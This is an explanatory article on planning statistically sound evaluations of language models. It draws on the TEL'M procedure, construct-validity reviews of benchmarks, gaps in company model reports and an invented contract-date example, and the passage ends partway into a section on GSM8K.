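# Designing measurement experiments for properties of language models

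## The parts of a measurement experiment

A measurement experiment on a language model is a planned set of test runs that estimates how far the model has a stated property on a stated task. The property might be accuracy, consistency between runs, or sensitivity to the wording of a question. Developers run these experiments to compare versions of a model, and buyers and governments run them to decide whether they can rely on a model. Much of the difficulty is in the planning, because a language model will answer almost anything, which makes it easy to count right answers without knowing what the count measures.

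### Models, prompts and trials

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the example "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word: in their illustration 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and very little to "of". To write a text, a program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. This random picking is sampling. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

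A prompt is the text that a model continues. Questions work as prompts because a likely continuation of a question is its answer. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin". The prompt usually includes more than what the user typed. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come first, and a tester may add worked examples or a required answer format. All of this text affects the probabilities, so a test result applies to a model with a particular prompt and may change if the prompt changes.

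Sampling also means that the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program picks something other than the most probable word. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero because of the way providers process many users' requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Because answers vary, testers distinguish an item from a trial. An item is one test question or problem, with whatever the tester needs to score the answer. A trial is one run of the model on one item, and testers may run several trials on the same item.

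A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of items with a rule for scoring them. One of the best known, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including medicine, mathematics and law. Benchmarks are attractive because the questions are already written and other people have published scores. However, the questions may be in a model's training data, and Jurafsky and Martin ask for test items that the developer has not trained on. The International Network prefers "evaluation" for a single set of tests and notes that others call this a "benchmark".

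### The five steps

Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, proposed a general procedure for such experiments. The name stands for "Test and Evaluation of Language Models", and all three worked at Dartmouth College, two in engineering and one in computer science. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Task.** Identify the problem that the model is supposed to solve.
2. **Property.** Decide what about the model's solutions is worth knowing, for example how often they are correct.
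3. **Metric.** Choose the rule that turns scored answers into a number for that property.
4. **Design.** Plan the measurement experiments: which items, how many, under what conditions, and with what statistical method.
5. **Execution and analysis.** Run the experiments and work out what the results support.

None of this would surprise an experimental scientist, but Cybenko and colleagues wrote it down because people testing language models were mostly not doing it. They called existing efforts "largely ad hoc", with results often "little more than anecdotal", and listed the common inadequacies in a table. They contrasted these efforts with testing in healthcare, radar signal processing and other areas of defence, where statistical test procedures have a long history. The comparison suits the procedure's intended users, who work on high-value commercial, government and national security applications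 and will act on the results. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for part of the work.

The complaint still largely held in January 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and asked for comments on its own draft set. The draft divides the work into three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Cybenko and colleagues cover much the same ground in TEL'M, but they supply a separate reporting form instead of making reporting part of the sequence.

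Cybenko and colleagues tried the steps on a toy problem. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even or odd number of ones. The property was whether accuracy falls steadily as strings get longer, without rising again. The metric was the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the decline to be steady. The design used random strings of up to 45 digits, with 50,000 strings in a smaller run and 500,000 in a larger one. The execution took under ten minutes on a laptop. The results were compatible with a steady decline for models trained on strings of 8 to 45 digits, but not for models trained only on strings of 8 to 15 digits. For the second group, at least 2.5% of the answers would have had to change in the smaller run, and at least 3.7% in the larger one.

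Parity is unusually easy to test because one line of code gives the correct answer to every item and the tester can specify exactly how to draw the strings. Most people who want to test a language model have neither advantage.

It is important to separate the property from the metric. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the criterion (what makes an answer good) from the metric (a mathematical function that quantifies the criterion). They warn that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer assess whether the metric was appropriate. For example, if "accuracy" means whatever the scoring script computes, nobody can object that the script computes the wrong thing.

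Design is the fourth step on the list, but Cybenko and colleagues advise testers to consider it at a high level from the start. The choice of property determines what data the tester must collect. Consistency, for instance, requires several trials per item, and a tester who learns this after the runs are over has to start again. Cybenko and colleagues add that, ideally, the end users, the model's developer and the testers would negotiate the experiments together. They also concede that following the steps in sequence will often be "aspirational", since unforeseen problems arise, and they ask testers to report any departures from the original design. Without such reports, a reader cannot rule out p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

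Carro and colleagues go further and map the elements of an evaluation without putting them in order. This is a reasonable way to describe other people's evaluations, but an order is more useful for planning a new one, as long as the planner can return to earlier steps. The International Network would start before the task, by asking why anyone is doing the evaluation, because the purpose shapes every later decision.

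### Notation and confidence intervals

Let X be the set of possible prompts and Y the set of possible answers. A model is a function L from X to Y, and L(x) is its answer to the prompt x. With sampling, L(x) is random, so a second trial with the same prompt may give a different answer.

D is the probability distribution of prompts in the work that the tester cares about. Sometimes D has an exact description, such as "all binary strings of length 100, equally likely". Sometimes it is a record of what people did. Cybenko and colleagues give the example of the prompts that users sent to ChatGPT in 2023. The tester draws N test items x₁, …, x_N independently from D.

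Suppose that the property is accuracy. Write T(x) for the correct answer to x, and let B(x) = 1 if L(x) = T(x) and B(x) = 0 otherwise. (TEL'M has a misprint at this point, "P(x) = T(x)".) The quantity of interest is the expected value of B(x) when x comes from D:

μ = E[B(x)], which is the probability that the model answers a randomly drawn prompt correctly.

Nobody can observe μ directly. The tester estimates it by the share of correct answers in the test:

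(B(x₁) + B(x₂) + … + B(x_N)) / N

This share varies by chance with which items the tester drew and which answers the model produced. Repeating trials on the same items averages out only the variation in the answers. Fifty trials on one item give a good idea of how the model does on that item, but almost no idea of how it does on the rest of D.

A confidence interval is a range that the tester computes from the results, using a method whose ranges contain the true value, μ, in a stated share of repeated experiments. If many testers each ran the same experiment on a fresh draw of items and computed a 95% interval, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain μ.

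Cybenko and colleagues describe the idea more loosely, as the chance that another test set of the same size would lead to a similar estimate, but the inequality they use concerns closeness to μ, which is the stricter meaning. The interval accounts only for random variation in which items are drawn. If the reference answers are wrong, or the items come from something other than D, every repetition errs in the same direction and the interval gets no wider.

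### An invented example: expiry dates in contracts

In this invented example, a firm has 12,000 supplier contracts and wants a language model to fill in each one's expiry date, so that its purchasing staff get a reminder before a contract lapses. The firm wants to know how reliably the model fills in the correct date.

In a first pass through the five steps, the firm might define the task as taking the full text of one contract and returning the date on which its initial term ends, or "none" if there is no such date. The property is accuracy, and the metric is the share of contracts for which the model's date matches the one a paralegal found. For the design, the firm draws 200 contracts at random from the 12,000, fixes one prompt in advance and plans one trial per contract. In execution, the model gets 180 of the 200 right, and the analysis gives an estimate of 90%, with a 95% confidence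 interval of roughly 86% to 94%.

This answers only one version of the firm's question, and a different choice at any step would have meant answering a different version.

The firm's task has a real counterpart in Hazy Research's *cuad_expiration_date*, a set of 882 samples from a Stanford group. It builds on earlier work in which annotators marked up clauses in 500 contracts. The model is given a single clause and must answer yes or no to whether it specifies the date on which the initial term expires. The clauses for which "no" is correct were chosen at random from the other clauses. This task is much narrower than the firm's, since someone has already found the clause and the model doesn't have to give the date. In a sample clause from The Atticus Project's *Open-Source Datasets*, the agreement runs "for a period of one (1) year from the Effective Date". A model can correctly classify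 this as an expiry clause and still fail to find the effective date elsewhere in the contract and add a year to it. The firm's own definition is also incomplete. The Atticus Project defines the expiration date as the end of the initial term, after which a contract may expire, renew or need renegotiation. If half the firm's contracts renew automatically, the purchasing staff may want the end of the current term instead, and then T(x) is a different date.

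The property to be measured depends on what "reliably" means. It could mean that the model is usually right, that it gives the same date each time, or that its answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. A model can be reliable in one sense but not another. For example, a model that always returned the date of signature would be consistent but almost always wrong.

The choice of metric still matters after the firm has decided to measure correctness. Suppose the model gets 80% of the contracts right on every trial, and gets each of the others right half the time. Its average accuracy is 90%. If the firm runs five trials per contract and counts a success only when all five are right, the expected score is about 81%. If one right answer in five is enough, it is about 99%. All three numbers accurately describe the same model, but the last is useful only if someone can pick out the right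 date from the five, and having to do that removes much of the reason for using the model. An average also treats all errors alike, although a date a year too late means a missed renewal and a date a week too early does little harm.

The next part is the design, which includes the choice of contracts and prompt. A random draw from all 12,000 contracts makes D the firm's archive. If the paralegal had instead taken the 200 most recent files because they were easiest to find, and most of them followed one template, the 90% would mainly describe the model's performance on that template. Using public contracts would save the paralegal time, but they may differ from the firm's own and may have been in the model's training data. A score from the first prompt somebody wrote may be well below what the model could achieve with a better one.

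The 90% could describe the model's expected accuracy on these exact 200 contracts (its benchmark accuracy) or on the whole archive they came from (its generalized accuracy). NIST has pointed out that the two may differ and require distinct calculations, as the trade publication Executive Gov reported. For the 200 contracts alone, the only uncertainty comes from sampling the model's answers, and enough trials will shrink it to almost nothing. For the archive, uncertainty also comes from which contracts were drawn, and only adding more contracts will reduce that part. The interval of 86% to 94% is for accuracy on the archive, which is what the firm cares about as long as its suppliers keep sending the same kinds of contracts.

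## What published evaluations leave out

### Eight common inadequacies

Cybenko and colleagues listed eight inadequacies that they had come across in published tests of language models, and suggested remedies for each.

| Inadequacy | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched task | The developer trained the model for one task and the tester tries it on another | Match training and testing to the task of interest |
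| Mismatched distribution | The test items are of the right kind but come from a different distribution than the training data | Match the items to the expected use, or to the training data |
| Public benchmark items | The model may have trained on them | Write custom items, or find out which benchmarks went into training |
| Too few items | The results are not statistically significant | Use statistical analysis to choose the number |
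| No error bounds | Readers cannot tell how far chance could have moved the score | Apply standard statistical procedures |
| Uninterpretable metric | The number means little to the end user | Fit properties and metrics to the user's field |
| Doubtful answer key | Nobody has established how good the reference answers are | Estimate their quality and report it |
| Missing details | Nobody else can repeat the experiment | Describe the experiment fully enough to repeat |

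The first two rows fit a model trained for one job, the case Cybenko and colleagues mostly had in mind. They fit a general chatbot less well, because its training data covers a vast range of subjects and outsiders seldom know what is in it. The second remedy probably shouldn't include the option of matching test items to the training data, because that measures how well the model learned the data, whereas a buyer wants to know how it will do on the buyer's own work.

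Cybenko and colleagues did not name papers with these faults or count how often each fault occurs, and they invited readers to judge for themselves. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a given fault affects one evaluation in ten or nine in ten.

### A count of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the property it is supposed to measure. Each article introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. The automatic screening agreed well but not perfectly with human labels on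 a sample of 50 articles, so it probably excluded some that belonged.

For 46 of the articles, a second reviewer repeated the review, and the mean kappa was .524. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: zero is what two people would reach by ticking answers at random, and one is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, the version that Bean and colleagues used works out as follows:

agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.524 ≈ 76%

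On average, two experts reading the same article would give different answers to about one in four of the 30 questions. Reviewers presumably agreed more often on plain facts, such as whether an article reports a statistical test, than on matters of judgement. The counts for the other 399 articles depend on one reviewer's reading.

If reviewers are as likely to tick a box wrongly as to leave one blank wrongly, a rare practice will look more common than it is, because most articles don't use it and so there are more chances to tick the box wrongly. The counts can be used to tell a rare practice from a common one, but they are too imprecise to show whether 53% is a majority.

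Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark measured, but they classed 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. Their example is "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. (The paper later gives the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but the results section makes clear that it is a share of those with definitions.) In 61.2% of cases the property was a composite of several abilities, and a single score for a composite doesn't show which ability caused the model's failures.

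Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. In one such benchmark, the model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what the participants believe. Constructed tasks such as parity are acceptable, but using one requires an argument that success on it is evidence of ability elsewhere. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

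Benchmark creators often took their items from datasets that were readily accessible. They relied entirely on this kind of convenience sampling in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles harder numbers. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%.

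Only 16.0% of the evaluations used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Using them more often would help less than that figure suggests, unless sampling improves too. The formulas are standard, but when the items came from whatever dataset was available, it is hard to say what population a confidence interval describes.

### Old complaints and conference checklists

Few of these problems are new. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers about evaluation methods from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into 22 recurring concerns. These include doubtful answer keys, small samples and missing details. Complaints about unclear scope and goals already appear in two papers from 1981. The review records what researchers have worried about but doesn't show how often the faults occur.

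Its most useful part compares the 22 concerns with two checklists that researchers fill in when they submit a paper, one for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and one for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6 of those 8, so 14 appear in neither. Both checklists cover how researchers divided data between training and testing, how they treated human participants, and whether others can reproduce the work. Neither covers construct validity (whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure), the quality of the answer key, or the choice of sample size.

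Even these counts are generous, because Dhar and colleagues credited a checklist if an item touched any part of a concern. Coverage is also no guarantee of compliance. Both checklists have an item on statistical uncertainty, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, many of them from the same conferences, came with uncertainty estimates or tests. (Some of those articles may predate the items.)

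Dhar and colleagues also looked at which concerns researchers still discuss. The share of papers discussing reproducibility rose from 1.7% in the period up to 2021 to 15.0% in 2022–2024. Seven concerns had no papers in the later period, including both concerns about statistical tests. Their absence doesn't show that the field has solved them. Researchers may still be discussing them, since the review has only 80 papers from those three years, and Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Miller on error bars for evaluations.

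Both reviews stop at 2024 and draw on academic papers, mostly from conferences. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. They also studied how people build benchmarks, not how people run them. Most of the scores that buyers see come from companies, which can run a well-built benchmark badly.

### Company reports

For a count made in November 2026, Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, took a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies and research groups published the reports between 2020 and 2026. In 22 of them, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports. The developer had rerun the rivals under one setup in only 8, as Mistral did for its Mistral 7B model. Eight included an evaluation by another party. Four gave results from more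 than one training run or a spread across runs, but none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did.

Leaving out a second full training run is understandable, since it costs as much as the first. Copying a competing model's published scores is harder to justify when that model can be downloaded for free, though it may be the only option when the model is not available to run. Türkoğlu asks developers to rerun competing models under one setup and to state which scores they copied.

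Two language models did the coding, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on these questions, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.88. A program checked that each quotation existed, but no person checked how the models interpreted the quotations. The sample excludes closed models and the 80 of 171 open architectures whose documentation linked to no paper. Those 80 are the least documented, so omissions are probably more common than the sample suggests.

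The evidence is less direct for closed models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The companies tended to publish evaluation results but explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test items. Across public results generally, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found at least one setting missing in 96.5% of cases. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel, may have no formal documents at all. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only 4 of 30 leading agents had published safety and evaluation documents of their own.

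A reader also can't tell from a single report whether the company ran other tests and didn't mention them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. When companies pick their own tests, they can each lead on some of them. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that these selections match what the companies test internally. They did not examine the longer technical documents, so some of the missing results may be public elsewhere.

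In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how three reports described their chemical and biological tests against a published reporting standard called STREAM. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because these were unusually detailed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing the prompts and tools, and stating what result would overturn the conclusion. The gaps also differed between companies. On one virology test that all three used, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

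### Which omissions can reverse a conclusion

A missing confidence interval is one of the less harmful omissions, because readers can often calculate it themselves. For plain accuracy on independent items, they need only the score and the number of items. One of the tests in Anthropic's report has 33 questions, so a score near 50% would have a margin of about 17 percentage points either way.

Leaving out the margin of error is more serious when the conclusion is a ranking. Suppose two models score 90% and 88%, each on its own random draw of 200 items. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of about 6 points either way, so the second model could easily be the better one. Similarly, a model that narrowly passes a threshold could easily belong below it.

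When two models answer the same items, a tester can often compare them more precisely by looking at where their answers differ. Two models that each get 20 items wrong might fail on the same 20 or on completely different ones. Outsiders can only check this if they have the result for every item, which would fit in a file of a few megabytes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a model made smaller to save computing costs performs as well as the original. None had released these results for the tasks in the claim, although three had released them for other tests. The paper points out that only the releasing organisation can supply the missing results, whereas a small sample can be fixed by testing more items.

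Differences in test conditions are more dangerous because collecting more data doesn't remove them. The virology test shows how large their effect can be. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. So o3 looks no better than o1 in the first format but clearly better in the second. OpenAI didn't conceal anything, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But Reed and colleagues object that the report didn't explain how the easier format might affect the results.

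If someone compared o1's 59% from OpenAI's report with o3's 44% from SecureBio, o1, the older model, would appear to be 15 points better, although it was 9 points worse under equal conditions. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole drop. The 22 reports with copied scores matter more than the absence of error bars, because narrow error bars would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

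Leaving out a comparison can also change a conclusion. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and about level on the other three, a much more worrying result for tests of dangerous knowledge. However, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison has the same fault as the one between o1 and o3.

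Unrepresentative items and badly defined properties also lead to errors that an interval doesn't account for. For example, a vendor might offer the firm with the 12,000 contracts a new model, citing 95% accuracy on the 882 samples of the public expiry-clause test. The vendor gives no interval, but the firm can calculate one of about 93.5% to 96.5%. Although this whole range is above the 90% that the firm measured for its present model, the new model might be worse at finding dates in whole contracts, because the public test is the narrower yes-or-no task. To find out, the firm could run the new model on the same 200 contracts and compare the two models' answers contract by contract.

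## Defining the task and the property

Nobody would have compared the vendor's 95% with the firm's 90% if each number had come with a written definition of the task and the property. Writing these definitions is the first two of TEL'M's five steps and takes little effort compared with running the tests.

### What makes a task testable

Cybenko and colleagues ask for at least three characteristics in a task: concreteness, consistency and observability.

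A task is concrete if the tester can describe it in ordinary prose, form hypotheses about how the model will do, and write down examples of good answers. "Knowing a lot of facts" and "doing my job" fail this test. One of their examples that passes is military planning, where the model must propose courses of action that are quantitative, logically consistent and in a predefined format. A reader could point to two steps in such a plan that contradict each other. The firm with the contracts could replace "help with our contracts" with a concrete task such as "return the date on which the initial term ends."

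Consistency means that the task suits the model's design and training. Captioning a picture is a fair task for a model that accepts both text and images. Asking ChatGPT to play Miles Davis's album *Kind of Blue* in 2024 was unfair because of copyright and the kinds of output it could produce. This requirement is hard to apply to a general chatbot with undisclosed training data, and Cybenko and colleagues themselves allow tests that deliberately go beyond what a model was built for. It helps to ask what a failure would mean. If the firm's contracts are scanned images and the model reads only text, a score of zero doesn't measure its ability to find dates.

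A task is observable if the end user can assess at least some meaningful properties of the answers, in numbers or in words. Writing a program meets this requirement because the user can run the program. Advising a firm on whether to renew a contract barely meets it, because the firm sees only the results of the choice it made. The requirement also applies to tasks about the model itself, such as working out how many attention layers (a part of its internal structure) it has. Anyone can look up this number if the model's code is public, but the vendor of a closed model may try to hide it.

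### From a task to a property

One task can have many properties worth measuring. Cybenko and colleagues list ten, which the table applies to the invented firm.

| Property | What the firm might ask |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the date right? |
| Sensitivity | Does the date change when someone rewords the prompt? |
| Monotonicity | Does accuracy fall steadily as contracts get longer? |
| Training efficiency | How much data and computing does it take to train a model for this job? |
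| Prompt efficiency | How carefully must staff write the prompt? |
| Explainability | Can a buyer understand why the model chose this date? |
| Extensibility | How much does further training on the firm's own contracts help? |
| Creativity | Can the model propose renewal terms that nobody had considered? |
| Ethics and biases | Does the model make more mistakes on contracts with foreign suppliers? |
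| Usefulness | Does a wrong answer still lead the paralegal to the right clause? |

Some of these properties conflict. A response that departs from known facts is less accurate but may be more creative. An inaccurate response can also be very useful. Cybenko and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't run but that a programmer can easily fix. They also admit that there are few principled proposals for measuring ethics and biases.

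They define a property formally as a set. Let F be the set of all functions from prompts to answers. A property P picks out the subset F_P of functions that have it, and the model L has the property if it belongs to F_P. "Always correct" picks out a subset too small to be of much use, so they relax it to something like "correct at least 95% of the time":

F_P = { f in F : Pr[f(x) = T(x)] ≥ 0.95, for x drawn from D }

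This definition includes D, the distribution of prompts, because the same model can have the property for one mix of contracts and lack it for another.

Bean and colleagues recommend giving a precise definition, stating its scope, acknowledging what it excludes, and measuring any sub-components separately. For the firm, the scope might be contracts in the present archive that exist as text, and the exclusions might be later amendments and automatic renewals. Where people disagree about what a word means, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what it doesn't cover, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

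To find an expiry date, the model must at least find the clause, find the effective date and add the term to it. A model that is right about 96.5% of the time at each step would score about 90% if the errors are independent (0.965³ ≈ 0.90). So would a model that never fails at the first two steps but gets one sum in ten wrong, and a calculator would be enough to fix that model's errors. To tell them apart, the firm could give the model the right clause and the effective date for some contracts and see whether it makes fewer errors.

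A score can also reflect abilities the test was not meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. A model that finds the right date but writes it in the wrong order fails an exact-match test. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that the tester can distinguish bad formatting from bad answers, though they accept combined scores where no single measure is adequate.

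### Kinds of evidence for validity

Construct validity comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check a test result against a person's "true" personality. As Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *ECBD*, the professional standards for educational tests define validity in terms of how scores are interpreted and used. On this view, a test is valid only for some purposes. For example, the public expiry-clause test is reasonable evidence of how well a model sorts clauses, but poor evidence of how well it keeps a renewal calendar.

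The weakest evidence for a test is that it looks right, which psychologists call face validity. Content evidence is stronger, and shows whether the items cover the important parts of the property and leave out other things. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on tests of stereotyping, in which one item is the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and has a mostly Muslim population. Both claims are true, so a model's preference for this item does not show that it would produce harmful stereotypes.

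Predictive evidence compares scores with later outcomes. If the firm tried several models, it could check whether those with higher test scores led to fewer missed renewals over the next year. Buyers often care most about this evidence, but it isn't available until the outcomes are known.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same property, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with tests of different properties. If the firm tried 20 models and they ranked in nearly the same order on the date test as on a test of following formatting instructions, the firm would have reason to suspect that the date test was mostly measuring formatting. Neither comparison works with only two or three models, since they can easily fall in the same order by chance.

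### Evidence-centred benchmark design

Liu and colleagues adapted a procedure from educational testing so that designers gather this evidence while building the benchmark. The designer first specifies the intended use: which models the benchmark will test, who will use the results, and how they should interpret them. The designer then works through five modules.

1. **Capability.** Define what the benchmark is to measure and explain how it relates to the intended use.
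2. **Content.** Assemble a pool of items and explain how each one draws out evidence of the capability.
3. **Adaptation.** Fix the prompts, worked examples and any further training, so that the conditions don't put some models at a disadvantage.
4. **Assembly.** Choose which items from the pool to use, and check that they supply enough evidence.
5. **Evidence.** Decide how to score each answer and how to combine the scores.

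For each module, the designer has to describe the choice, justify it, and support the justification with theory or data. For the firm's content module, the description would be "200 contracts drawn at random from the archive". The justification is that these are the contracts the staff handle. As support, a purchasing manager could read 20 of them and confirm that the end date of the initial term would have been enough to act on.

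Liu and colleagues applied their worksheet of 20 questions to three well-known benchmarks and found plenty of description, less justification and hardly any support. SuperGLUE, a collection of eight older datasets, is supposed to measure general language understanding, but its creators never explained how components such as "causal reasoning" contribute to it. HELM, a much larger collection, reuses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, partly to measure social bias. BoolQ was not designed for this, and Liu and colleagues found no argument in the HELM paper that it would work. When the three benchmarks' creators defended their metrics at all, they mostly said the metrics were standard or had been used in earlier work.

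Liu and colleagues examined only three benchmarks, and they read the papers that introduced them but not the websites or code, so some of the missing arguments may exist elsewhere. They also have not shown that designers who follow the procedure produce better benchmarks, and they leave that to future work.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models came from 31 families, and those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge and summarisation, and 39 were meant to measure safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers gave benchmarks the same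 label if their creators said they were measuring similar things. They used at most 1,000 items per benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If the labels indicate what the benchmarks measure, two benchmarks with the same label should correlate strongly, and more strongly than two with different labels.

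Before doing so, they dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models had too small an advantage over the typical one, and another four because output formatting had made their rankings disagree with HELM's. On the ten remaining benchmarks that HELM also includes, the average correlation with HELM's rankings was 0.74. This offers limited reassurance, because the comparison used only three models and came after the worst disagreements had been removed. The main analysis covers the other 48 benchmarks.

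Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly. Except for summarisation, their rankings were about as similar to those from capability benchmarks with other labels, so a ranking on "reasoning" was much like a ranking on "knowledge". Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they shared a label. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

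Desai and colleagues checked this with the answers to individual items. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that language model m gets item i right depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

They fitted this formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per language model across both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted the fifth of the answers they had held back. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict no better than one shared ability, the two benchmarks probably measure much the same thing.

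| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same capability label, average | 0.012 |
| Same safety label, average | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues treat this separation as a success because over-refusal tests were meant to catch what refusal tests miss. But models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the two rankings are strongly inversely related. A single ability in the formula can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions,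 which may account for part of the 0.062. The two sets of tests could largely be measuring the same general readiness to refuse, with opposite scoring.

Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format also predicted agreement, and did so better than sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, the effect of the label disappeared. Free-text refusal tests use such graders, so format and label overlap, and the coefficients are probably less precise than they look. The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

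Finally, Desai and colleagues examined some individual benchmarks. BBQ tests for bias with questions about ambiguous situations, such as who is strong if Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is a practical problem because companies releasing a new model often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model predicts from a list of personal attributes whether someone earns over $50,000, and loses points if its predictions differ by race or sex. Scores on it correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, perhaps because models that have learned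 more about existing inequality reproduce it in their predictions.

The finding about capabilities does not establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size rises with vocabulary because both rise with age. Similarly, large, recent models do better than small ones at nearly everything, which would make reasoning and knowledge scores rise together even if the abilities were separate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Their results still show that, across such a wide range of models, a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning in particular.

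The weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Doctors similarly score a newborn baby on five signs that need not go together. But a good result on one bias test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. The broad pattern held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024.

### What GSM8K can support

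GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. A similar, invented problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling three quarters of them. The answer is 24, and the grader accepts only an exact match. Bean and colleagues used GSM8K to demonstrate their eight recommendations, and it did fairly well against them.

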